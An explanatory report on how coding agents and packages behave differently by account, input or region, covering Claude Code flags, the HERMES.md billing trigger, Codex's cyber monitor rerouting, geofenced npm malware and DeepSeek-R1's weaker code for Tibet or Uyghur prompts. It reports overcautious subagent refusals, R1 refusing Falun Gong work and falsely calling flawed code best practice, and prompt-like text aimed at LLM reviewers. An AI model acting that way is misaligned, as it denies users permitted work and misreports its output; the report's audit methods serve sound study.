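Users can't turn on the staff behavior by setting `USER_TYPE` in the public program, because the staff code isn't there. When Anthropic builds the public version, the build tool treats the staff check as false and deletes the staff branch, which can then never run. This is called dead-code elimination. Someone could therefore read the whole public program without finding the staff prompt, the verification agent or the undercover rules. The build also removes two internal tools, including one that let staff change the program's configuration during a session. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* counts 44 switches for unshipped features that the public build also sets to false.

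Feature flags, by contrast, leave both branches in the public program. The client fetches each flag's value from Anthropic through GrowthBook, a service for running experiments, and stores it on the user's computer. Nearly all flag names begin with `tengu_`, after Claude Code's internal codename. The source contained separate GrowthBook keys for staff and for everyone else.

One flag in the leak, `tengu_sage_compass`, controlled the advisor tool, which sends the whole conversation to a stronger model for guidance before the agent commits to an approach. Two people with identical copies of Claude Code could give the agent the same task and get different code, because only one had a second model reviewing the plan. Anthropic now documents the advisor tool, but it is still unavailable when the client doesn't fetch flags.

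To find a branch deleted from the public build, an outsider needs the original source or a copy of the staff build. Every public copy contains a remote flag's name and both of its branches, but not the value Anthropic sends for a particular account.

### Documented differences between accounts

The clearest confirmed case affected people who had turned off telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Anthropic's servers cache the part of a conversation they have already processed, and the cache expires after five minutes or an hour without use. Subscribers normally got an hour, but those who set `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` got five minutes. After a ten-minute break, the server had to process their entire conversation again, which is slower and costs more.

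An Anthropic engineer explained on GitHub that turning off telemetry also stopped the client from fetching flags, so it used the built-in default cache lifetime of five minutes. He disputed that this was a twelvefold penalty, because an hour-long cache costs more to write. His explanation suggests that the shorter cache was a side effect rather than a punishment for opting out, although it still left affected users worse off. Anthropic listed the fix in the release notes for version 2.1.108, released in mid-April.

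Cache lifetime still depends on the account, but the rule is now public. According to Anthropic, Claude Code requests a one-hour cache lifetime by default only for subscribers who are within their plan's included usage. The one-hour lifetime applies to the main conversation and a small set of background requests that Anthropic chooses on its servers.

In another case, Anthropic's pricing page stopped listing Claude Code in the $20 Pro plan in April and showed it only in the Max plans, which start at $100. Willison found no announcement apart from the pricing page. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, then wrote that the company was running a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. Anthropic changed course within hours. The pricing page was a poor way to tell who was affected, because it showed everyone a restriction meant only for those sign-ups.

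The evidence is thinner for a reported test of plan mode, in which Claude Code outlines its approach before writing code. *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that a developer found a flag called `tengu_pewter_ledger` in the program, with four variants named `null`, `trim`, `cut` and `cap` that show users progressively less. Such a flag is evidence that accounts could get different plans, but not of how many accounts got each one or whether the finished code was any worse.

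Differences between users can also come from ordinary releases. In March and April, some users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to the reasoning bug, the word limits and a lower default for how long the model thinks. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Two users who compared results during those weeks could easily have suspected that Claude Code treated their accounts differently, when the difference came from which model they used or how long they had left a session idle.

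### What an audit of one account can establish

An auditor who installs the public version of Claude Code, signs in with one account and captures every request gets good evidence of what that build sent for that account with that day's flag values, but little evidence about other accounts. If Anthropic assigned an experiment at random to 2% of accounts, the auditor's account would have a 2% chance of being included. With ten accounts, the chance that at least one was included would be about 18%, and the auditor would need 149 to reach 95%.

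Starting by reading the program takes less work, because every copy contains the flag names and the code that uses them. The auditor can then look up the stored values for a few accounts and test only the flags that seem likely to matter. This works for experiments that run through the client, but it would miss a change made entirely on Anthropic's servers.

Starting each test of Claude Code from a clean installation, which is normally good practice, can mislead an auditor. Anthropic's *Environment variables* warns that a feature controlled by a flag can be missing from the first session after an installation or upgrade, because the client is still fetching the flags. An auditor who reinstalled before every run could keep testing only first sessions. The first session can also start in a different permission mode, which changes how often the agent stops to ask for approval.

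Privacy settings can cause the same kind of confusion. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` stops flag fetching when set to any value, even `0`, so a tester who sets it to `0` to turn telemetry on turns off both telemetry and flag fetching. Connecting through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud normally stops the fetching too. A tester who compared such a connection with a direct one might attribute a difference to the provider when it came from the flags.

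Since the leak, Anthropic has documented much more of this. It now publishes a list of features that don't work without flag fetching, including Remote Control and the advisor tool. The setting it added in November stops the fetching without turning off telemetry. Using it makes a comparison between accounts cleaner, but it also removes differences an auditor may be looking for, so the auditor would need to run the test with flags on as well.

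Running without flags also changes how the agent behaves. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic says that as of November 6, Claude Code asks the user or refuses an action if telemetry or flags are off and the server can't check the action. It no longer falls back on its built-in classifier unless the user has chosen that classifier in the settings. An agent tested with flags off might therefore stop partway through a task it would finish for most users.

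None of these methods covers the staff build. Anthropic may or may not have dropped undercover mode since March, and an outsider's copy of Claude Code would look the same either way.

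## Routing decided on the server: the HERMES.md charge and Codex model switching

In April 2026, Anthropic charged a Claude Code subscriber $200.98 for extra usage while 86% of their plan's weekly allowance was still unused. The text `HERMES.md` in a recent commit message triggered the charge. The rule behind the charge apparently ran on Anthropic's servers and, unlike a per-account feature flag, had no name in the client, so the user could find it only by changing the input and watching what happened.

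That year, OpenAI's servers sent some Codex requests to a less capable model when they flagged the request or the account's recent activity as a cybersecurity risk.

### A commit message that changed the bill

Anthropic's Max plans cover a set amount of use each week for a flat price. Anthropic bills "extra usage" separately, by the amount used. On April 25, GitHub user sasha-id reported that Claude Code 2.1.119 was drawing on extra usage even though their plan had plenty left.

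A blogger, Arthur, in *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*, reproduces the smallest test from the report. It creates a new repository, commits one tiny file with the message "add HERMES.md" and asks Claude Code to say hello. The server refused the request with the message "You're out of extra usage". Small changes to the test gave these results:

| What the test repository contained | Result |
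|---|---|
| `HERMES.md` in the commit message | Refused: out of extra usage |
| `hermes.md` in the commit message | Worked normally |
| `HERMES.txt` in the commit message | Worked normally |
| `AGENTS.md` in the commit message | Worked normally |
| A file named `HERMES.md`, not mentioned in the commit message | Worked normally |

The rule was therefore case-sensitive and needed the full filename. The software company MindStudio prints the string in lowercase in its account of the case, so a reader would look for the wrong trigger. The last row suggests how the string reached the server. Claude Code puts recent commit messages in the prompt, so it sent the string even when the user only said hello.

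Arthur infers that something then searched the whole request for signs of a third-party harness. Anthropic may want to detect such harnesses when they run on its flat-rate plans, and one of them could have `HERMES.md` in its system prompt. But a plain text search can't distinguish that prompt from a former colleague's old commit message that mentions the same filename.

This explanation is plausible, but the tests don't prove all of it. The refusal came back as an API error, so the server made the billing decision. But the client could have recognized the string and marked the request for the server. Searching the client for `HERMES.md` would not have ruled that out, because Anthropic could have encoded the string, as it did with the date-line marker's lists.

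Anthropic's support staff acknowledged the bug three times and called it an "authentication routing issue", according to MindStudio. They then refused a refund, writing that the company was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors" that caused incorrect billing. Several readers on the forum Hacker News thought an AI had written the reply. Anthropic issued refunds and credits days later, after the Hacker News thread drew 512 comments and a post on X about the case reached 1.4 million views.

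### Finding a trigger by repeated halving

To find the string, sasha-id cloned the repository and tested orphan branches, which can hold the same files without the earlier commits. If the error disappears on such a branch, the trigger is probably in the commit history rather than the files. sasha-id then ran a binary search, repeatedly testing half of the suspect text and keeping whichever half contained the trigger.

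Suppose there are 1,000 suspect phrases. The tester puts 500 of them in the prompt. If the error appears, the trigger is among those 500, and if it doesn't, the trigger is among the other 500. Repeating this halves the number of candidates each time, so finding the trigger takes ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Checking the phrases one at a time could take 999. A million phrases would take 20 tests by halving.

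Halving a single phrase takes more care, because a cut can split the trigger. If one half ends in `HERM` and the other begins with `ES.md`, neither half will cause the error. A tester can avoid this by trimming from one end at a time. For a 64-character message, six tests are enough to find the shortest opening stretch that still causes the error, which shows where the trigger ends. Trimming that stretch from the front then shows where the trigger begins, in at most six more tests.

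The method assumes a single trigger. If there are two independent triggers, the search finds one, but the error continues after the tester removes it, so the tester has to search again. A rule that requires two phrases together is harder to find, because once the phrases are in different halves, neither half causes the error on its own. The tester then has to keep one half in place while dividing the other.

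The effect also has to be visible. In sasha-id's case, it became obvious only when the extra-usage credit ran out. Before that, the requests apparently succeeded and the only sign was the charge. A tester with credit left would have had to check the balance after every request, and could have picked the wrong half if the balance updated slowly.

Finally, the result has to be repeatable. If a trigger worked in only 90% of runs, a search of ten single tests would reach the right phrase about 60% of the time, since one missed error sends every later test to the wrong half. Running each test three times and counting any error as a positive would raise that to 99.5%, but would take 30 requests instead of ten. Repetition doesn't help if the company changes the rule during the search, or if the account actually runs out of usage. Sending a known harmless message and a known trigger every few tests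 would catch both problems.

The tester also has to control what reaches the prompt. Claude Code includes only recent commits, so deleting half of a long history can bring older commit messages into the prompt. Capturing the request shows which text each test covered.

### The OpenClaw reports

On April 30, the developer Theo Browne reported a similar problem with OpenClaw, another agent harness. Browne wrote that if a recent commit mentioned OpenClaw in a block of JSON, Claude Code would "either refuse your request or bill you extra money".

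Some Hacker News users reproduced at least part of this. Arthur describes one who created a repository with the commit message `{"schema": "openclaw.inbound_meta.v1"}` and sent Claude Code the prompt "hi". The session disconnected immediately and the usage bar jumped to 100%. Another user reported that a single "hi" cost $0.20 in extra usage. Several others saw nothing unusual, and one suggested that Anthropic was running an A/B test, with different behavior for different accounts.

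Arthur thinks the rule may have applied only to certain accounts or may still have been rolling out. That would explain the mixed results, but so would a change on Anthropic's servers between attempts. The evidence is also weaker than for `HERMES.md`, because the two successful reproductions had different effects and Arthur lists no control tests, such as the same JSON with another product's name. Some accounts probably had trouble with commits like these, but it isn't clear which part of the text caused it.

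Arthur groups these cases with a third, which is a different kind of problem. Claude Code attached a reminder about malware to every file the model read, and the text of the reminder was in the client. It included "you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code", without repeating that this applied only to malware. Subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task, refused ordinary work on a server program about half the time. They all got the same reminder, but only some followed it literally, so a single paired test would have shown very little.

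### How OpenAI selected Codex requests

OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it might remove major obstacles to large-scale hacking. In the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks, OpenAI described a two-stage monitor.

A fast classifier first decided whether a prompt or response was about cybersecurity. If it was, a second model assigned it to one of OpenAI's risk categories. "High risk dual use" covered work that could serve either defense or attack, such as complex exploits and large-scale scanning. "Harmful actions" included working malware and password theft. OpenAI listed sending some high-risk traffic to less capable models as one of several uses for the results.

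OpenAI also tracked each account's risk over time, using strikes and expert reviews. People who often used the model for high-risk work had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber program to keep access to the model's advanced abilities. Two users could therefore send the same prompt and get answers from different models if their earlier requests differed or only one had verified their identity.

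OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as much dangerous activity as possible and acknowledged that this would sometimes block low-risk use. On a set of difficult examples, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the model responses that the second stage flagged were really high-risk or harmful. Those examples were borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the figures don't give the error rate for everyday coding. Outside testers also found 132 cases that the monitor missed and should have blocked.

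### A switch that users found in their logs

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, warned developers that the new safeguards might affect security work while the company calibrated them, but it did not mention a change of model. Readers of the system card could learn that a switch was possible, but Codex did not yet notify users when it happened.

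In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, a Codex user on the Pro plan reports that on February 12 Codex worked normally in the morning but was much slower and felt very different by the afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the server's record of a completed response listed the model as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`.

That log entry is strong evidence of a switch, because the model name came from OpenAI's server. The entry doesn't include a reason, but the user suspected the cybersecurity checks after finding a post on X and a similar complaint on GitHub. The user later wrote that the problem had come back even after identity verification, so that remedy didn't always work. Some of the February flags reportedly came from a bug that OpenAI soon fixed.

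A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted the company as saying that people who had lost access to the model could regain it by verifying their identity. According to the quote, OpenAI also planned to add notices throughout Codex that would tell users about the rerouting and link to the verification page.

By the end of April, Codex did show a notice, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's documentation. A flagged request went to GPT-5.2, and repeated flags could send every request from the account there. Users had reported dozens of false alarms on GitHub. One user was refactoring a user interface, another preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third working on a video downloader that used the developer's own browser cookies. In reply to one report, OpenAI staff said it would help them tune the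 classifier.

Vaughan suggests checking for a switch by sending Codex the harmless prompt "echo test" and reading the model name in the output. This would reveal rerouting of the whole account but miss a switch triggered by the content of a single request, because "echo test" contains nothing for the classifier to flag. To detect that kind of switch, a developer has to record the model name for every request during real work.

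### Extra checks and verified access

OpenAI changed the arrangement for GPT-5.6. It said on a help page for the model that users would see a message while an additional safety check ran. Codex would continue the response if it passed and withhold it if it didn't. Users who didn't want to wait could sometimes retry with Luna, a faster and less capable version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control".

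The check could still depend on the account. If a user had made many requests that OpenAI's systems considered risky, the check could temporarily apply to everything they sent to the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, including work unrelated to security. Codex might then be slow to build an ordinary web page because of requests the developer had made the week before.

False alarms continued. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), published in late August, lists three examples, all routine defensive work: reviewing how a program stores passwords and keys, assessing a known flaw in a dependency, and writing a test that feeds a program random input.

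A later, shorter version of the help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes a delay followed by an answer or withheld content, but it no longer mentions Luna or repeats the promise about silent switching. Users can no longer point to a current promise on that page, but the omission doesn't show that silent switching has returned. OpenAI may simply have removed details specific to GPT-5.6.

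Developers who call OpenAI's models directly through its API are treated differently. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models as recent as GPT-6 Cyber, says the company may temporarily revoke access and return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. If a business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each customer, OpenAI can restrict one customer, but without those identifiers it may restrict the whole organization. Users can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

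Verification has also become more demanding. In February, individuals could verify their identity on a web page. OpenAI now has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Red requires separate approval. If access fails for an individual approved for Daybreak, OpenAI's list of things to check includes identity verification, the user's plan, Advanced Account Security and hardware security keys. Applicants may have to describe their organization and their planned defensive work, and OpenAI says approval is not automatic.

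Approval can also determine which model a name refers to. The API accepts aliases, which are names that stand for a particular model. OpenAI says the model an alias refers to can change and depends on the customer's approved access. Two companies could therefore run the same program with the same model name and reach different models.

### Errors, notices and silent switches

The `cyber_policy` code shows a developer that OpenAI refused the request and why. The `HERMES.md` error was just as easy to detect, but its stated reason was misleading, so finding the cause took hours of testing. In the February Codex case, the request succeeded, and the only direct evidence was a model name in a detailed log.

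Even that depends on the server reporting the model it used. In August 2026, some ChatGPT users found a similar mismatch. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user had requested `gpt-5-6-thinking`, but the server's data showed `gpt-5-5-mini`, and ChatGPT gave no notice. In *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models*, another user reported that the interface still displayed GPT-5.6.

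The cause of that mismatch is unclear. One affected user saw a warning about suspicious activity after four days, and others suspected VPNs or account sharing. But the problem seemed to continue for someone who opened a new account from a new home IP address, which is some evidence against a simple rule based on the account or address. A later post said that OpenAI had deployed a fix that helped some users, so the problem was probably at least partly a fault. The reports don't link the mismatch to the cybersecurity checks.

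If the server reported no model name, or the wrong one, users would have to infer the model from its answers, and halving would take many more runs. If the usual model solves 80% of a set of tasks and the weaker one solves 65%, telling which one is answering, with a 5% chance of error, would take about 90 runs. A ten-step search would need about 900 runs and would reach the right phrase only about 60% of the time. It makes more sense to establish statistically that the served models differ before looking for the trigger.

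Account-level rules also make testing harder because each test can affect the next. OpenAI wrote that new risky activity could extend the period of extra checks. A developer who resubmitted flagged code in smaller and smaller pieces might add to the account's record each time, until even the harmless pieces got the extra check. Using a new account for every test would avoid this, but a new account would lack the history that may have triggered the check.

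## Developer packages that acted only in chosen countries

Some developer tools behaved differently by location before coding agents did. In March 2022, almost three years before Claude Code's first release, the maintainers of two popular JavaScript packages added code that acted only on computers that appeared to be in certain countries. One package displayed a message and the other overwrote files. Anyone could download the code for both location checks, so analysts could use methods that don't work on code that stays on a provider's servers.

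A package is reusable code that developers install from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Packages depend on other packages, so developers run a lot of code they never chose. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 others, and that npm runs a package's install scripts with the user's full privileges.

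### Protest code in es5-ext and node-ipc

The milder case was es5-ext, which had nearly 13 million downloads a week. According to Checkmarx's *New Protestware Found Lurking in Highly Popular NPM Package*, version 0.10.54, released on March 7, 2022, added a script that looked up the computer's timezone in a list of Russian ones during installation. The script did nothing unless it found a match, in which case it printed a "call for peace" that urged Russians to seek reliable news about the war in Ukraine.

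*Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the check. It used the computer's timezone setting as a stand-in for location, so a developer in Moscow whose computer was set to UTC would not have seen the message, but one who had moved abroad and kept Moscow time would have. The list of timezones also included `Europe/Simferopol`, the timezone for Crimea.

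The maintainer disclosed the condition. Socket's release comparison for *es5-ext* shows a comment in the script explaining that it broadcasts the message "when package is installed in Russia, otherwise no-op". The maintainer also gave his reasons on GitHub.

Version 10.1.1 of node-ipc, published the same day, used an outside service to locate the computer's IP address. If the country name in the reply contained "russia" or "belarus", the code overwrote the user's files with a heart emoji. Snyk's *Alert* (2022) shows that the package stored both names in base64, so a text search for them would have found nothing. The README didn't mention the change. The code also used a random number so that it continued only three times in eight. A single test from a Russian address would probably have shown nothing, and a tester would have needed seven runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage.

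Snyk's advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting node-ipc package* (2022), credits Tyler Resch with finding the malicious code. The code is easy to spot when the release is compared with the previous one, because only 68 lines are new in a file of more than 1,000. Those lines contain a web request and encoded text. The maintainer removed the code after about 15 hours, and Snyk suspects a complaint on GitHub prompted the removal.

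The maintainer then switched to a protest with no location condition, which saved a text file to the user's desktop. When the protest reached the Unity game engine a week later, users reported it because they had found the file.

Brown (2025) describes at least 28 npm packages with code that disabled the controls on Russian or Belarusian websites, but only for Russian-language users.

### Iranian settings as a trigger in 2026

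In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP spread a worm called CanisterWorm. ThaiCERT's *New “CanisterWorm” Malware Targets Kubernetes via npm, Deploys Kamikaze Wiper* (2026) links the worm to more than 45 npm packages. TeamPCP then used the same infrastructure to distribute a program that wiped Iranian computers.

Eriksen published the program's check in *CanisterWorm Gets Teeth*. The check read the timezone from a system file, or from a system command if the file was missing, and the locale from the variable `LANG`. An Iranian timezone or the locale `fa_IR` counted as a match. The check could therefore match a Persian-speaking developer in Canada, and it would miss a server in Tehran set to UTC and English.

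The program also checked for Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers. On computers with Iranian settings, it wiped every server in the group, or only the one machine if Kubernetes was absent. On other computers, it installed remote-access malware across the group, or exited if Kubernetes was absent. An analyst who ran this version on an ordinary test machine outside Iran would have seen very little.

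The published code clearly shows the condition, but it is uncertain whether the program destroyed any data. Eriksen told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that there was no reliable way to tell, and that the group may only have wanted attention.

In May, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package for calling Mistral AI's models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) confirms that version 2.4.6 was available for about three hours and ran a script that collected credentials. When a developer's program imported the package on Linux, the package downloaded a second file, which contained the location check.

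R4shSec (2026), in *Reverse Engineering the Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Affecting Mistral==2.4.6 (Part 1)*, found that this file stopped if the system language was Russian or the computer had fewer than two processor threads, as some malware-testing machines do. If the computer had an Israeli or Iranian locale and timezone, the file picked a random number from one to six and tried to delete everything if the number was two. Even with the right settings, a tester would have needed 17 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion attempt. R4shSec took the Russian exemption as a sign that the attackers were Russian, but anyone could have added it.

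### Searching, tracing and rerunning

Analysts can start by searching a program for code that reads a timezone, a locale or the location of an IP address. A search for `Intl.DateTimeFormat` would find the check in es5-ext, and one for `/etc/timezone` would find the check in TeamPCP's program. But code for calendars, logs and translated menus also reads this kind of information.

Guo and colleagues tested the detection of malicious packages more broadly, running 11 tools on 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 ordinary ones. A tool that flagged any use of sensitive functions caught 98.7% of the malicious packages but also flagged 6,234 of the ordinary ones.

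*Data-flow tracing*, also called taint analysis, shows what a program does with a value. The analyst or tool marks the value where the program reads it and follows it through variables and function calls. GuardDog, which uses this method, caught 89.9% of the malicious packages, and 97% of its alarms were correct. It mainly looks for private data being sent to the network. Finding a location condition takes an extra step, because the program may never send the timezone anywhere. The analyst has to follow the value to a comparison and then examine the code that the comparison controls. In node-ipc, the analyst would follow the location service's reply to the country name, then to the comparison with two decoded words, and finally to the function that overwrites files.

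*TriggerScope* automates this kind of analysis for Android apps, but it can miss hidden behavior. *Difuzer* (2021) reports that TriggerScope can't identify one app that checked whether it was running in an emulator, a simulated phone of the kind analysts use.

Guo and colleagues found that checks on the surrounding system were among the hardest evasion techniques for the tools they tested. The paper gives the average detection rate as 39.5% in its results and 51.7% in its introduction, so the tools missed roughly half of these packages or more. Only 81 packages in the collection used such checks, and some may not have looked at location.

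The analyst can also run a paired test on an isolated machine. For es5-ext, changing the timezone is enough. For node-ipc, the analyst can fake the location service's reply and run the code several times. The test works only if the analyst tries the right settings and waits long enough. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) gives the example of an app that behaves normally until two weeks after installation.

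### A branch that ordinary tests miss

*Symbolic execution* works out which inputs lead to each branch of a program, so the analyst doesn't have to guess them. This harmless function chooses a greeting from the timezone and the number of minutes since midnight:

```python
def greeting(zone, minute):
    if zone == "Pacific/Auckland":
        if 7 * minute + 5 == 3624:
            return "Kia ora"
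        return "Good day"
    return "Hello"
```

A tester in Berlin always gets "Hello". A tester who tries every timezone once will see that Auckland gets "Good day" and may conclude that this is the only condition. The third greeting appears in one timezone during only one minute of the day, so a run that picks at random from 400 timezones and 1,440 minutes has a 1 in 576,000 chance of finding it. Even 10,000 such runs would have less than a 2% chance.

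Symbolic execution replaces the two inputs with unknowns, *Z* and *M*, and works through the function like this:

1. At the first `if`, it writes a formula for each direction: *Z* = "Pacific/Auckland", or *Z* is anything else. Both are possible, and the second leads to "Hello".
2. It follows the first direction to the next `if` and adds the new condition. To reach "Kia ora", the inputs must satisfy *Z* = "Pacific/Auckland" and 7*M* + 5 = 3624.
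3. It passes this formula to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver returns *M* = 517, which is 8:37 in the morning.
4. The analyst runs the function with those values and sees "Kia ora".

If the number in the code were 3625, *M* would have to be a fraction. The solver would report that no whole minute works, and the analyst would know that the branch can never run.

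In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues applied this method to real malware with a tool called MineSweeper. The analyst chooses which inputs, such as the clock or network messages, to treat as unknowns, and MineSweeper can suggest some by monitoring what the program reads. It executes instructions normally when they don't involve an unknown, which keeps the formulas small. In each of the four tests, fewer than 0.006% of instructions involved one.

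| Program | Input that triggered it | Branches that depended on the input | Time to analyze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | Date | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky, an email worm | Date and hour | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger | Title of the open window | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN, an attack tool | Network commands | 14 | 21 minutes |

MineSweeper found all the known triggers in the two worms and the keylogger. For NetSky, it found that the attack ran on February 26, 2004, between 6 and 9 a.m. The keylogger searched window titles for a keyword one character at a time, which created so many branches that MineSweeper became very slow until the researchers gave it a short description of what the search function does. The test covered only four programs, which is a small sample.

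Later researchers still had to do some of the work by hand. *Malware MultiVerse* (2021) calls symbolic execution promising for this purpose but found no fully automated solution in the work it reviewed.

### What defeats these methods

Obfuscation, or making code deliberately hard to read, works best against text searches. It works less well against a tool that monitors the program as it runs, because the program must decode its own instructions before executing them. Both worms in the MineSweeper tests were compressed to prevent static analysis, but MineSweeper still found their triggers.

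A trigger is harder to identify when the program stores only a *hash*, a scrambled version of the value it is looking for. The program scrambles the user's value in the same way and compares the two, and a solver usually can't work backward from the hash to the original value. Hashing gives timezones little protection, because there are only a few hundred names and an analyst can hash them all. Guessing a username or a private hostname is much harder. Brumley and colleagues suggest running the hidden branch anyway, which shows what it would do but not who would trigger it. They also point out that no tool can find every trigger in every program, since that would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible.

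Obfuscation can also make a package easier to detect. In tests by Guo and colleagues, more tools caught packages that combined four or more evasion techniques than packages with fewer. *CASHEWS* (2026), which prepares packages for review by language models, assumes that attackers may insert prompt-like text to influence the model's verdict.

**Code that a package downloads later** is a bigger problem. An advisory on the malicious Mistral package, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44736 · Pypi · Mistralai* (2026), correctly describes everything in the package but calls the behavior of the downloaded file "unknown". Someone could have read every line of version 2.4.6 without learning that the downloaded file behaved differently for Israel or Iran. R4shSec found that condition only by getting the file itself. TeamPCP also kept changing its program and taking it offline, and its server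 sometimes sent visitors to a music video, so two analysts who followed the same link on the same weekend could have found different things.

**A country check that runs on a server** may leave no trace in any file the analyst can get. Aikido describes malware from the same family, in the Python package durabletask, that contacted a server and ran whatever script the server returned. The server could have sent different scripts to different countries, although Aikido doesn't report that it did.

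In node-ipc, by contrast, an outside server supplied the country name but the package itself checked it, so an analyst could find the condition in the code. Symbolic execution can treat a server's reply as an unknown value, as MineSweeper did with TFN's network commands. This shows which replies the program would act on, but not which users would receive those replies.

### Applying the methods to a coding agent

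All four methods work on an agent's client program. In Claude Code, a search for `Asia/Shanghai` would have found the date-line check, but not its XOR-encoded lists. Tracing `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` from where the program reads it would have led to the same function, no matter how Anthropic had encoded the lists.

A paired test that changed only the timezone would have missed the marker because the marker also required a custom base URL. Symbolic execution of the whole client would probably be slow, but the date function is small enough to analyze on its own. The function searches the hostname for keywords, much as the keylogger searched window titles, so the symbolic execution tool might need the same kind of help.

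The other obstacles matter more for a coding agent than for most packages, because an agent can depend on remote flags and normally runs commands sent by a server. Symbolic execution of the client could show that it would run almost any command if the server sent the right reply and, in some modes, the user approved, but not whether users in Tehran and Toronto get different commands. That could be decided on the provider's servers or in the model's weights, which contain no readable branch to trace.

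## Code and advice that vary with the user's stated region or language

Researchers who suspect that a model treats some users differently have to compare what it writes for different users when there is no branch in the code to trace. They can state the user's region in the prompt or translate the request while keeping the task the same. In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, more often wrote code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In July 2026, Amplifying, which measures which products coding agents recommend, found that three agents gave different recommendations to developers who asked in Chinese.

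Neither study found evidence that anyone had planted the difference on purpose, unlike the triggers that researchers have deliberately trained into models.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography. The researchers sent each task with a system prompt that began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Some prompts also named a type of organization, a region or group, or both. One ended "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these additions was relevant to the tasks.

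CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt. That number fits a design that paired each of 12 general settings with each of nine regional or political ones (both counts include "none") and added 13 named organizations without a region. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with every version, which gave 250 outputs per version and 30,250 per model. It ran the full 671-billion-parameter model directly because DeepSeek's app and API might have added their own filters.

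Another language model then scored each output from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen outputs. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1's outputs were vulnerable 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open-source model in the same comparison, so R1's rate wasn't unusually high. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet". That is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. CrowdStrike calls it an increase of almost 50%, which readers could take to mean that half the code was flawed.

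In one payment task, R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt named no client. When the prompt said the client was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 hard-coded secret values, read user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP. The output still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices".

A follow-up test combined several of the sensitive terms in one request for a website about Uyghurs. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. In 35% of repeated attempts, R1 also stored passwords insecurely. CrowdStrike says websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws, but it gives no rate for them. Because the Uyghur prompt combined so many terms, the comparison also can't show which ones mattered.

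R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always accepted them. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one sentence. CrowdStrike ran the model without an external filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights. A developer notices a refusal immediately but could use insecure password storage for years without realizing it.

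### A side effect of training?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could have affected its code. This would be a form of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on others.

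CrowdStrike presents this only as a possibility and says it lacks the information to settle the cause. Its own data might help, because one of the additions was "run by the Islamic State", a group that Western developers' models presumably also associate with harm. If those models also wrote worse code for the Islamic State, that would support the idea that negative associations lead to worse code. The post doesn't report those results or include a response from DeepSeek.

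The scores may also be inaccurate. A person checked only 85 outputs, fewer than one per version of the prompt, which is too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate on code for Tibet. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the region from the judge. If a comment in the code mentioned Tibet, the judge might have scored the same flaw more harshly. CrowdStrike also doesn't say how it treated refusals when calculating the percentages, which matters most for Falun Gong.

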